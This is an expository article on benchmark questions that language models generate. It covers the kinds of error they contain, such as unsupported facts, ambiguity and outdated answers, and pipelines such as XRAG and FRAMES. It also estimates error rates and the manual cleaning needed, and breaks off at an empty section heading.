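# Benchmark Questions Written by Language Models: Error Rates and the Manual Cleaning They Require

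## What a benchmark question needs, and why models are asked to write them

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use the scores to choose a model or decide how to train the next one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent an ability nobody can measure directly. In its example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct answer.

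Each item in a question-answering benchmark consists of a question, the documents that support it, and a reference answer (also called the answer key or gold answer). The tested model is given the question but not the reference answer, and a program then compares the model's answer with the reference answer. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 17% used a language model to judge the answers. Under either method, the reference answer is treated as correct.

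People can write items by hand, or a developer can give source documents to a language model, called a generator, that writes both the question and the answer. In the same review, 43% of benchmarks contained handcrafted items, 43% reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 31% contained material from language models. These shares overlap because many benchmarks mixed their sources. The review stops at 2024, and the share containing material from language models is probably higher now.

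Many generated questions test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from the results. The harder ones are multi-document questions, which a system can answer only by combining facts from two or more documents. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of these questions built from news articles. One question is how much Walmart and ALDI together gave to the victims of Hurricane Helene. One article gives Walmart's $10 million, another gives ALDI's $1 million, and six more on related subjects serve as distractors. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) presents FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require between two and fifteen Wikipedia articles.

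### A sound item

Here is an invented example. The first document is a page of local history:

> Osterby has four bridges, only one of them a footbridge. The footbridge opened in 1931. Its designer was the engineer Marta Lind.

The second is a museum's web page from March 2024:

> The engineer Marta Lind died in Kalvik in 1958. Her cousin Jonas Lind, also an engineer, died in Torsund. The Kalvik museum, under its director Eva Holm, keeps the drawings of both.

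The question is "In which town did the designer of the Osterby footbridge die?" and the reference answer is "Kalvik".

This is a good item for four reasons. The documents support the answer, so readers can check it. The question has only one answer. Answering it requires both documents, because the first doesn't say where Marta Lind died and the second doesn't mention the bridge. The answer also won't change over time, because her place of death is fixed.

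Writing a question with only one defensible answer takes more work than it seems to. More than 50 finance professionals wrote the items for *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research questions, and each question had to specify the company, period, accounting definition, unit and numerical precision where these mattered. If any one of these is missing, "What was the company's profit?" can have several defensible answers. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) covers a scholarly tradition full of legitimate disagreement, so it ties each question to a named source, scholar or school to get a single answer. AI-assisted prompting produced its candidate questions, and experts decided which ones to keep.

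For the third condition there is a formal version. *HopWeaver* (2025), a method for generating multi-document questions, treats such a question as a path of facts, each linking one entity to the next. The example's path is

⟨(footbridge, designer, Marta Lind), (Marta Lind, place of death, Kalvik)⟩.

Each fact must come from exactly one document, and no single document may connect entities that are not neighbours on the path. If the local history page also placed the designer's death in Kalvik, a system could go straight from the first entity to the last, and the item would test only search. Current pipelines put this requirement in the generator's instructions, which the generator may not follow. *DocSkill* (2026), which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, instructs the generator to use at least two pages and to make sure no single page is enough for the complete answer.

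### Six ways to break it

Small changes ruin the item. Each row below introduces one kind of error.

| Kind of error | Question | Reference answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported fact | In which town did the designer of the Osterby footbridge die? | Kalvik, in a house fire | There is no fire in either document |
| Wrong combination of true facts | In which town did the designer of the Osterby footbridge die? | Torsund | An engineer named Lind did die there, but it was Jonas |
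| Unanswerable question | At which university did the designer of the Osterby footbridge study? | Any answer at all | Neither document covers her education |
| Ambiguous question | In which town did the designer of the Osterby bridge die? | Kalvik | The town has four bridges |
| Question answerable from one document | In which town did Marta Lind, designer of the Osterby footbridge, die? | Kalvik | With her name in the question, the museum page is enough |
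| Outdated answer | Who directs the museum in the town where the designer of the Osterby footbridge died? | Eva Holm | Correct in March 2024, wrong once someone else has the job |

These kinds of error overlap. A generator that writes an unanswerable question and answers it anyway has also made the first error. An unsupported fact can also appear in the question, for example if it refers to "the prize-winning designer" of a bridge that never won a prize.

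Wrong combinations of facts are especially hard to catch because each fact is correct on its own. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that language models can write biographies in which each fact is verifiable but the facts belong to different people with the same or similar names. Scoring methods that verified one fact at a time overestimated the accuracy of these texts. The study used open models of the Llama-chat generation, which have long been superseded, but the problem remains, and a model that writes multi-document questions has to combine facts across documents every time.

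Questions can remain ambiguous even after a deliberate attempt to remove ambiguity. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns the day's news into multiple-choice questions. In a separate step, the model that wrote the questions was made to review them and discard vague ones and ones with unclear dates. Human reviewers still rejected an item about the date on which Pope Francis entered hospital "as of March 22, 2025". That date does not settle which hospital stay the question is about.

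A date prevents the sixth error if it is used properly. Krishna and colleagues put "As of August 1, 2024" in front of a question about which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League. They also had annotators recheck their items three months after collection, and dropped 5.5% because the answers were no longer true. People had written those items, so human-written questions have this problem too. It also gets worse as a benchmark ages. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the questions in five popular benchmarks whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of those questions had an outdated reference answer. One benchmark still listed China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India was marked wrong. The percentages are approximate because an automatic search supplied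 the up-to-date answers, and human reviewers found about 90% of a sample faithful to the evidence the search had retrieved.

### What counts as a hallucination

Papers about generated questions tend to group bad items under the word "hallucination", but researchers do not agree on what it means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Early technical work used the word for text unfaithful to a given source. Researchers then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add claims the source cannot confirm. As language models spread, many authors began to use the word for any false statement about the world, and some for conflicts with instructions or faulty logic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of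 hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the overlapping schemes themselves as an obstacle to measurement. *HalluScore* (2026) uses the word only for unsupported real-world facts and calls every other wrong output an "error".

The house fire in the table is a hallucination under nearly all of these definitions. Torsund is harder to classify because, although it contradicts the two documents read together and is therefore intrinsic under the old scheme, it also merges different entities' attributes. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a study of how to judge summaries, lists such merging among the things that make a sentence difficult to evaluate. The other four kinds need not contain a statement that was false when written, so the word "hallucination" does not fit them.

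Kim and colleagues propose limiting the term to confident mistakes. This makes sense for chatbots but doesn't help with answer keys, which contain no hedges, so every wrong key counts as a confident mistake.

The old, source-based meaning of "hallucination" works best for test items. An item is hallucinated if its question or reference answer states something the documents do not support. This definition always covers the first kind of error, but it covers the second only if the checker judges the combined claim instead of each fact separately. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore exclude most of the errors in the table or include all of them. Krishna and colleagues reported that more than 30% of the items from their generator were hallucinated, but did not define the word. Liu and colleagues blamed hallucination for factual errors in general, but they had annotators judge separately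 whether a question was natural, whether it was answerable and whether the answer was correct, which is far more useful for finding out what went wrong.

### Why developers turn to generators

The obvious reason to have models write benchmark questions is that they cost far less than experts. Experts earned about $100 an hour to write and validate GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions designed to resist a web search, according to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). *RARE* (2026), a method for testing search over collections full of near-duplicate documents, has GPT-5 write ten candidate questions per item and filters each against five criteria, at a cost of 22 to 35 cents per finished item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes 1,854 textbook problems made for $515, or about 28 cents each. Li and colleagues generated and machine-checked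 2,350 news questions for $4.21, less than a fifth of a cent each, though each question draws on a single article and is much easier to write than a multi-document question.

One hour of a GPQA expert's pay would cover about 285 generated items at 35 cents each. This understates the cost of generation, because the 35 cents covers only the computing and not the hours people spend finding the bad items. Krishna and colleagues tried generating items to avoid expensive annotation, but went back to human writers after seeing the results.

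The second motive for using models is the need for fresh questions. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and the pages behind them can end up in the training data of later models, which then answer from memory, a problem called contamination. Liu and colleagues point to an older multilingual test on which one model answered 47.5% of the questions without retrieving anything, which makes it unsuitable for testing retrieval. For their own benchmark they used news from June to November 2024, after the training cutoff of the models they tested. GPT-4o got 6.3% right without the articles and 75.4% with the two supporting ones. Models trained later may have seen the same news, so a developer who wants an uncontaminated test has to keep making new ones. Generators have an advantage over expert panels in this respect. Li and colleagues can produce a new set every day from the previous 24 hours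 of news. Bean and colleagues still advise checking model-written items for contamination. The check is needed even when the source material is new, because a generator can draw on its training data.

An organisation that builds a RAG assistant over its own private email, tickets and wikis can't learn from a public test whether the assistant works on them. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) note in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* that no widely adopted dataset reflects company-internal knowledge, so they invented a company, with about 500,000 synthetic documents and 500 questions. Others generate questions from the real collection. For *chATLAS* (2026), an assistant for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN, physicists give a model one document or passage at a time and tell it to play a student, an experienced analyst or a domain expert. The model writes a realistic question that the text answers, plus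 a reference answer based only on that text. Software then checks relevance, answerability and correctness, and people inspect a sample. *SHELF* (2026) points out that tests built this way from a user's own documents are easy to refresh, but what counts as a right answer depends on the model that generates it.

### Why a wrong answer does more harm in a test

Wrong answers also turn up in training data, the examples from which a model learns. Developers often tolerate them there because a few bad examples among thousands have a limited effect. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a small mathematics model on problems with a rising share of wrong answers. Its accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were.

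Zhu and Kang think this does harm. Earlier researchers had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong answers were right. They also corrected a set of real database-query examples, in which 62% of the sampled items had errors, and models trained on the corrected version did 5% to 12% better.

A test with a reliable answer key can expose bad training data, which the developer can fix before training again. But there is usually no second test to expose errors in the key itself. When the key is wrong, a model loses the point for a correct answer and gains it for repeating the mistake, and the score doesn't reveal the error. If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye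 and Mueller, 2021) estimated that errors affected at least 3.3% of the labels, on average, in ten widely used test sets, and showed that a modest rise in that share can make the worse of two models look better.

Errors in the answer key matter most for good models. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a large part of its remaining "mistakes" may be mistakes in the key, which hide its real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this problem in popular benchmarks. The errors also persist because developers rarely revisit answer keys after release. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traced wrong keys that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from earlier datasets.

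## Generating a question from several documents

While building XRAG, Liu and colleagues found that models given two articles and simply asked for a question that needs both often write two separate questions and join them with "and". The combined question needs both articles, but hardly anyone would ask it, and a system can answer each half without connecting the two. The team therefore split the work into small steps, each with its own prompt, and used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for all of them.

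### The XRAG pipeline

The articles in a pair have to be related, or the question will connect unrelated facts. Liu and colleagues used software to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in the headlines of about 100,000 English news articles. They used headlines because a name in a headline usually belongs to the main subject of the story. They then looked for pairs of articles published within two weeks of each other whose headlines shared at least two names. GPT-4o checked that the articles were related, with instructions to compare high-level topics and pay little attention to details. For pairs in two languages, where name matching worked badly, they searched for articles about 117 international events instead.

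Shared names are weak evidence that two articles can be combined into one question. Two stories about the same company and the same hurricane can give figures that overlap or that changed between weeks, and comparing the stories' high-level topics will not reveal this. The software can also pair a story about Marta Lind with one about her cousin if both headlines mention only "Lind" and "Kalvik".

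Next, GPT-4o summarises each article in at most 180 words. The originals have more than 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words. Liu and colleagues included this step because questions written straight from the articles often asked about trivial details and tended to repeat the articles' wording, which lets a system find the answer by matching strings. The prompt therefore asks for the key points in words that overlap little with the article's own. It also bans pronouns and partial names, which prevents some ambiguous questions later.

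This step is risky because summaries drop conditions such as "up to" or "over five years", and a model that has to avoid the article's words will use near-synonyms that sometimes mean something else. These changes are hard to undo because none of the later prompts contains the full articles, and only the human annotators go back to them.

One published XRAG question asks whether the United States or Germany won its first gold medal of the 2024 Olympics earlier. Both won it in swimming on 27 July, and Germany is the right answer only because the American gold came in the last race of the day. If the summary had kept the date but dropped the race order, the question would have had no answer.

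From each summary, the model writes one to six question-answer pairs that each take one step of reasoning. One question is "In which event did Germany win its first gold medal?", and its answer is "400-meter freestyle on July 27". The pairs split the text into separate facts that the next step can match up. The model can invent a fact at this stage. It can also drop a qualifier, because the prompt limits each answer to 12 words.

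The linking step produces the multi-document question. The model receives both lists of simple pairs, looks for a common theme, picks at least one pair from each list, and writes a question of at most 25 words that can only be answered using all the chosen pairs. Each of the four question types has its own prompt. The examples in this table come from Liu and colleagues, and the last column gives the error that each type seems most prone to.

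| Type | What the system has to do | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Add up or merge information from both articles | How many Oscars did Meryl Streep win? | The figures overlap or measure different things |
| Comparison | Compare a number, date or fact | Who started performing earlier, Adele or Ed Sheeran? | The two values use different dates or definitions |
| Multi-hop | Follow a chain from one fact to the next | Who acted in Ang Lee's latest movie? | The chain runs through two people with the same name |
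| Set | List everything of one kind | What are the continents in the southern hemisphere? | The articles do not cover the whole list |

Of the 1,000 items from English article pairs in the finished benchmark, 313 are aggregation questions, 260 are comparison questions, 215 are multi-hop questions and 212 are set questions. Some of the sample questions in the prompts have answers that change over time, such as one about Ben Stiller's three most recent films. A generator that imitates these samples will write questions that go out of date.

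All four prompts tell the model not to just join the simple questions together, but it may still do so. The guidelines for XRAG's annotators warn against a question that asks both how many Spanish cities would install giant screens for the Euro 2024 final and which teams reached the semi-finals. They also warn against "How many regions are targeted by Israel's aggressive stance and confirmed Ismail Haniyeh's death?", which combines two facts into a sentence that makes no sense.

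The model writes the reference answer last. It may use only the new question, the simple pairs behind it, both summaries and the publication dates. Seeing the summaries again gives it a chance to correct a mistake in the simple pairs. However, the question has already been written and may have no answer, and the prompt has no instruction for that case. When Liu and colleagues tested models without any articles, they did tell the models to output "None" if they could not answer. Without that option, a generator is likely to make up an answer to an unanswerable question.

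### "Pledged" and "donated"

The question about Walmart, ALDI and Hurricane Helene went through this pipeline and then passed a human check. Liu and colleagues print it in German, with the verb *gespendet* ("donated"). The reference answer is that the donations exceeded $11 million. In the first article, Walmart, Sam's Club and the Walmart Foundation are "increasing their commitment to $10 million". In the second, the American Red Cross thanks ALDI for "its pledge of $1,000,000".

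A pledge is a promise to donate, and the money may arrive later, partly as goods, or never. Read strictly, the quoted sentences establish what the companies promised but not what they had paid. News reports use "pledge" and "donate" loosely, and the ALDI article later mentions "making a donation", so the question is defensible for ALDI. The quoted sentence about Walmart mentions only a commitment.

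The word "exceeded" is harder to justify. $10 million plus $1 million is exactly $11 million, so the total exceeds that only if there was a further contribution, which neither quoted sentence mentions. The full articles may mention one, or the word may have been introduced during summarising or translation. The question also needs a date, because the company had promised less before this increase and may promise more later.

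These flaws can affect scores. XRAG uses three language models as judges, which ignore differences in phrasing but reject an answer that conflicts with the reference. They would probably accept "$11 million" but not "exactly $11 million", which contradicts "exceeded" in the reference. A system might also answer that the companies pledged $11 million and that the articles don't report what they paid. The judges could easily mark this answer wrong, although it is the most accurate of the three.

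The item is easy to repair by asking how much the two companies had pledged by a certain date and giving $11 million as the answer. Both figures were copied correctly, so a checker who verified only the numbers would have passed the original.

### Using one prompt instead

In early experiments for FRAMES, Krishna and colleagues gave a model several Wikipedia articles and a single instruction to write questions that needed all of them. The model produced many hallucinations and struggled to write questions that strictly required more than four articles. The researchers removed the hallucinated items by hand and gave the rest to the same model, which answered only about 32% correctly. They concluded that the legitimate questions were hard, although some of the failures may have come from errors the cleaning missed.

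The instruction was good enough that FRAMES reused its core as a guide for human writers. Those writers also preferred to combine only a few articles. About 36% of the finished questions need two, 35% need three and 16% need four.

With a single prompt, the model works from the full articles when it writes the answer, so no details are lost in a summary, but there are no intermediate results to inspect. With XRAG's method, a developer can look through the summaries and simple pairs to find where "pledge" became "donated". Neither team ran both methods on the same articles, so it is unclear how much the extra steps improve accuracy. They don't solve the problem, since XRAG's annotators kept only about half of its English items, though they also rejected questions for being unnatural.

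### Starting from the answer

Both of these methods write a question and then look for its answer. Other designs start from known facts and build the question around them. This removes many errors, but makes the questions or the documents less realistic.

RIKER, which Roig (2026) presents in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, generates fictional facts first and then the documents. A program fills a database with fictional people, properties and contracts, then inserts the records into templates for leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, so no language model writes any of the text. All the documents draw on the same people, so the agent who closes a lease in one document also files the sales report and receives the staff evaluation. If the program generated each document separately, the same employee might have two different managers, and questions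 that span documents would have no sensible answer.

Because the facts are in a database, a query can compute the total monthly rent from any number of a landlord's leases. RIKER also deliberately includes unanswerable questions about people who appear in none of the documents. A developer worried about contamination can generate a new collection at any time. Roig tested four models on four collections made with the same settings. The scores of the two best models varied by 1.5 percentage points, those of the weakest by 6.1, and the broad ranking stayed the same.

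However, the documents are much tidier than real ones. Roig notes that they lack scanning errors, inconsistent formatting, specialist jargon and conflicting sources, and regards success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. The Walmart problem is very unlikely to arise in RIKER, because a database would store pledges and payments in separate columns. This makes the answers reliable but removes a difficulty that readers of real documents face.

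An answer is reliable only if the query that produces it matches the question. One of RIKER's sample questions is "How many leases were active in Q3 2024?" Someone has to decide whether a lease that ended on 1 July counts. If the query treats that lease differently from how an ordinary reader would, every item made from that template has the same flaw.

SynthKGQA uses real facts. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) describe it in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*. It starts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as (footbridge, designer, Marta Lind). They used Wikidata, a large public graph, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The procedure has four steps:

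1. A program cuts out a connected piece of the graph, typically with 20 to 100 facts.
2. The model writes a question, an answer, a list of the facts used and a formal database query that expresses the same question.
3. The program runs the query on the whole graph. It discards the item if the results do not include the model's answer, or if the query does not use the facts and names the model listed.
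4. Another model rewords the question to make it sound more natural.

Only about 10% to 25% of the candidates reach the final dataset. The query can also return answers that a model reading two summaries would miss. One question asks who directed the Italian film, originally in French, based on *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. The generator answered Fernando Cerchio, but the query returned a second film that fits, by Henri Decoin, and the dataset records both directors.

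Running a query again with some of the names left out can also reveal shortcuts. One question is which instrument Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish both play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so a system can ignore Geffen's child. A multi-document question has the same fault if it can be answered from one document. Using this check, Cattaneo and colleagues found shortcuts in about 26% of their training questions, and they allowed none in the test set.

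The drawback is awkward wording, especially in longer questions. Cattaneo and colleagues limited each question to six facts because longer ones became convoluted. Two annotators rated each of 150 test questions. For questions based on a single fact, 96% of the ratings indicated no fluency problems, compared with 65% for chains of three facts and 71% for chains of four. Each of these groups had only 7 to 13 questions, so the trend is rough. For 92% of all questions, both annotators agreed that the wording matched the query at least mostly. The remaining 8% matter because even a correct query can return the wrong answer to a question that doesn't match it.

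A knowledge graph doesn't guarantee correct questions either. Cattaneo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in several older, widely used graph datasets were factually correct. Also, the evidence for a SynthKGQA question is a set of database entries, so testing a system that reads documents would require finding a text for each fact.

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) keeps real documents by starting from Wikipedia sentences with footnotes. A human editor has already written each sentence and chosen web pages to support it, so the model doesn't have to find the connection. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then checks that the cited page supports it. Many pages fail this check because they have gone offline or did not load completely. The model turns the surviving claims into a small knowledge graph. A program hides one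 entry, which becomes the answer, and the model builds a question by adding the remaining entries one at a time. To make a longer chain, the program merges two graphs when the hidden entry of one is visible in the other.

Do and colleagues generated 1,838 questions with GPT-4.1-mini for about $18, or one cent each. In a human check of 200 items, 189 (94.5%) met every criterion, ten had badly formed questions and one had an invalid answer.

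That result is excellent, but it is little evidence about long chains of facts. Only 6.2% of the questions in the published benchmark combine two graphs. About 74% use a single graph, though its claims can come from different web pages, and 20% contain a deliberate false premise. A random sample of 200 would include about a dozen questions that combine two graphs, too few to judge how reliable such questions are.

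The combined questions can also be very unnatural. One asks for the largest gas supplier "in a specific region" of Moldova in more than 70 words, almost three times XRAG's limit. Its statement that the company cut off supplies "roughly 9 months ago" makes sense only if the reader knows that the question dates from 29 September 2025. Do and colleagues include that date in the prompt when they test models, and anyone who reuses the questions has to do the same. The method produces only short answers, and Do and colleagues expect that it would need a substantial redesign for sources other than Wikipedia.

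None of these methods suits a company that wants to test an assistant on its own emails and tickets. RIKER would replace the documents with invented ones, SynthKGQA needs a knowledge graph that somebody has to build first, and IRB needs Wikipedia's footnotes. Such a company will probably have to generate questions the way XRAG does and deal with the errors.

### How errors add up

A simple model shows why questions that need more facts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that an item depends on *k* facts, that the generator gets each one right with probability *p*, and that it combines them correctly with probability *q*. If these events are independent,

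P(item is right) = *p*^*k* × *q*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.9, the result is 0.95² × 0.9, or 81%, for two facts and 70% for five. The table compares these values with those for a generator that makes fewer factual errors and for one that combines facts more reliably. The last row is for 15 facts, one from each article used in the longest FRAMES questions.

| Facts | *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.99, *q* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.98 |
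|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 70% | 86% | 76% |
| 15 | 42% | 77% | 45% |

When a question combines two facts, wrong facts and wrong combinations contribute about equally to the error rate, so it makes little difference which of them a developer reduces. When it combines five or more, accuracy on the individual facts matters much more. These values are only illustrative, because Liu and colleagues did not measure *p* and *q* separately.

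In practice, the events are not independent, and errors often occur together because one bad summary can spoil every fact taken from it. The formula then underestimates how often the item is right. If two facts were always right or wrong together, the item would be right 86% of the time instead of 81%. Some errors are also harmless. The answer to a comparison question can still be correct when a date is wrong, as long as the order stays the same. A sum, however, is wrong if any of its figures is wrong, unless another error cancels it.

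Other effects make the formula too optimistic. XRAG's linking step searches for facts that seem to belong together, and a mistake can create a false connection. If a summary calls both cousins "the engineer Lind", their facts fit into one chain. The facts used in questions may therefore be wrong more often than the average fact. The value of *q* can also fall as *k* rises, because there are more facts to keep apart.

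The formula accounts only for whether the answer is correct. A question with a correct answer can still be ambiguous, unnatural or answerable from a single document.

### Evidence from summaries and long documents

Summarising several documents involves much of the same work as writing a question that links facts from them. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model received between two and ten news articles or conversations and had to list the information in them about a given subtopic. The documents came from a dataset that records every relevant point in each one. A language model compared the summaries with these points, and Belem and colleagues counted anything without a match as hallucinated.

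The average hallucination rate varied with the model and the number of documents, reaching 45% for news and 75% for conversations. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 of the generated points and found that most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general. In the news summaries, fabrications made up between 0% and 9% of the errors, depending on the model and task, and distorted details, such as one person's opinion presented as a general fact, made up between 9% and 37%. Only these two kinds of error would leave a test item unsupported by its documents, so the overall rates overstate that problem.

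The number of documents had little effect on the overall hallucination rate. Between two and ten documents, the rate changed by about five percentage points or less for most models, although Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose by up to ten. The study did not test single documents, so it cannot show whether going from one document to two increases hallucination.

The type of task made a clearer difference. When Belem and colleagues asked only for points that several documents shared, the hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. More than half of the errors in this task were points that the documents did not share. A similar error can occur in XRAG's linking step, where the model also has to decide whether two texts are about the same thing.

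Belem and colleagues also asked about subtopics that none of the documents covered, and told the models to reply that they had found nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew. This is worrying for a pipeline that writes the question first, especially since XRAG's answer prompt does not tell the model that it may decline.

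Roig provides the missing comparison between one document and several, because RIKER includes both kinds of question about the same collection. Results depended heavily on the total length of the documents. At about 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.5, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 94% on single-document questions and 95% on questions that combined documents. At 128,000 tokens, it still scored 95% on single-document questions but only 69% on those that combined documents. Weaker models had trouble even with the shorter collection, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 73% on single-document questions and 49% on the others.

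Some of these wrong answers are mistakes rather than fabrications. A model can get a total wrong because it overlooked a document or added incorrectly, so Roig reports such errors separately from hallucination. Whatever the cause, a benchmark developer cannot use a reference answer with a wrong total.

RIKER measures fabrication directly with questions about people or details missing from the documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, such questions. At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other top models did so 5% to 7% of the time. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model tested invented answers more than 10% of the time. The study did not include the strongest generators of late 2026, which may do much better.

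Two news articles are far shorter than any of these collections, so length probably explains few of XRAG's errors. Length is a bigger concern for developers who put a whole document collection into the prompt and ask for questions about it.

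## Measuring how many generated questions are wrong

People have to read a generator's items and count the bad ones to find out how often it fails. The raw error rate is the share of generated items that are bad before any filtering or cleaning, and the residual error rate is the share still bad afterwards. Yield is the share of generated items that pass checking. When there are too many items to read, researchers run an audit, where people check a random sample to estimate the rate for the rest.

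For multi-document questions, the FRAMES trial and the XRAG annotation both produced raw figures. Both used generators from 2024.

### The FRAMES trial

Krishna and colleagues used a single prompt to have a model write questions from several Wikipedia articles. Each question had to make sense without the articles and have a single-word answer. The model also had to explain its reasoning and list the fact it took from each article. More than 30% of the questions and answers were hallucinated.

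The only worked example in the prompt is a bad question. It asks which bird of the family Ardeidae went extinct around 1690 and was known for living on the ground, and gives the dodo as the answer. Ardeidae are herons, but the dodo was a pigeon. The example also credits its three facts to three different articles, although an encyclopedia entry on the dodo would cover them all. A model that imitated this example would write questions that contain false descriptions and can be answered from one article. Krishna and colleagues do not report testing a different example, so the effect of this one on the error rate is unknown.

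After the hallucinated questions were removed, the same model answered about 32% of the rest correctly. On the human-written FRAMES questions, it scored 40.8% from memory and 72.9% with the right articles in the prompt. Krishna and colleagues do not state whether it had the articles when it scored 32%. If it did not, the generated questions were a little harder than the human-written ones. If it did, its score was far below the comparable 72.9%, and many of the remaining reference answers may have been wrong.

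The paper also doesn't report the number of generated items, separate counts for bad questions and bad answers, or the error rate for each number of articles. The main text describes the generator only as "a state-of-the-art LLM", but the caption under the prompt identifies it as Gemini-Pro-1.5-0514, the May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Without the sample size, readers can't tell how precise the 30% is. Statisticians express this precision as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. If 31 of 100 items were bad, the interval would run from 23% to 41%. If 310 of 1,000 were bad, it would run from 28% to 34%.

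Krishna and colleagues went back to human writers, but these numbers alone are a weak reason to do so. With 30% of items bad, they would have had to read about 1,180 drafts to get 824 good questions, which is manageable. The model's difficulty with more than four articles would have affected few questions, since only about 13% of the finished FRAMES questions need that many. However, the 30% covers only hallucinations. Ambiguous questions and questions answerable from one article would have reduced the yield further, and nobody reported how many there were.

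### XRAG's count

Liu and colleagues used a pipeline to generate 2,950 items from pairs of English articles, and a professional annotation team checked all of them. The annotators found about 90% of the questions natural and 72% answerable. They accepted 54% of the answers as correct, including some they had corrected themselves. About 1,500 items, or 51%, passed every check.

These percentages all refer to the full 2,950 items. If each applied only to the items that had passed the previous check, about 1,030 (35%) would have remained, but the final set has 1,500. Taking 54% of 2,950 gives about 1,590, and the roughly 90 items missing from the final set probably had correct answers but unnatural questions.

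The yield of 51% overstates how well the generator did, because it includes the corrected answers. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 1,500 items at random for the benchmark, and annotators had corrected 128 of those. If the other 500 were similar, the share of raw items that were usable as written is

(1,500 × 0.872) / 2,950 ≈ 44%.

The raw error rate was therefore about 56%. This is an underestimate, because a second check found that 8% of a sample of the kept items were still ambiguous or poor. Accepting questions that are correct but clumsy lowers the rate to about 53%.

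We can also estimate where the pipeline failed from the annotators' separate judgments. About 830 of the questions had no answer in the articles. Another 530 or so were answerable but had wrong answers that the annotators didn't correct, although they were allowed to. Liu and colleagues don't explain why, but finding the right answer in the full articles may have taken too long. If we include the roughly 190 answers that the annotators did correct, the generator got about a third of the answerable questions wrong.

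Even a perfect method for recognising unanswerable questions would have removed only 28% of the items, and about a third of the rest would still have had a wrong answer.

### The same generator in four languages

Liu and colleagues ran the same steps on pairs of articles, one in English and one in another language. From about 1,000 items per language combination, they got 487 good ones for German, 680 for Spanish, 332 for Chinese and 420 for Arabic. The overall yield was 48%, close to that for English pairs, but Spanish yielded about twice as many good items as Chinese. At these rates, a developer who wanted 1,000 good items would need about 1,500 drafts for Spanish and 3,000 for Chinese.

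How natural the questions sound explains little of the difference in yield between languages. Annotators judged about 90% of the questions natural in both German and Spanish, yet the yields for these two languages differ by 19 percentage points. The share judged natural was about 84% for Chinese and Arabic.

GPT-4o may have understood some languages better than others, but it showed no obvious weakness in Chinese when it later answered the finished questions, scoring 59% with Chinese articles and 56% with Spanish ones. This comparison isn't decisive, because the annotators had already removed the items on which it had done worst.

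The annotators may have differed in strictness. Among the 300 items used for each language, they had corrected 4 answers for Spanish, 9 for German, 16 for Chinese and 37 for Arabic. A lenient annotator accepts more items and corrects fewer, which is the pattern for Spanish. The articles could also be responsible, because coverage of the same event may overlap more in one language than in another. Liu and colleagues report no experiment that separates these explanations. A developer cannot assume that an error rate measured in one language will hold in another, even with the same model and prompts.

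### Lower rates from easier tasks

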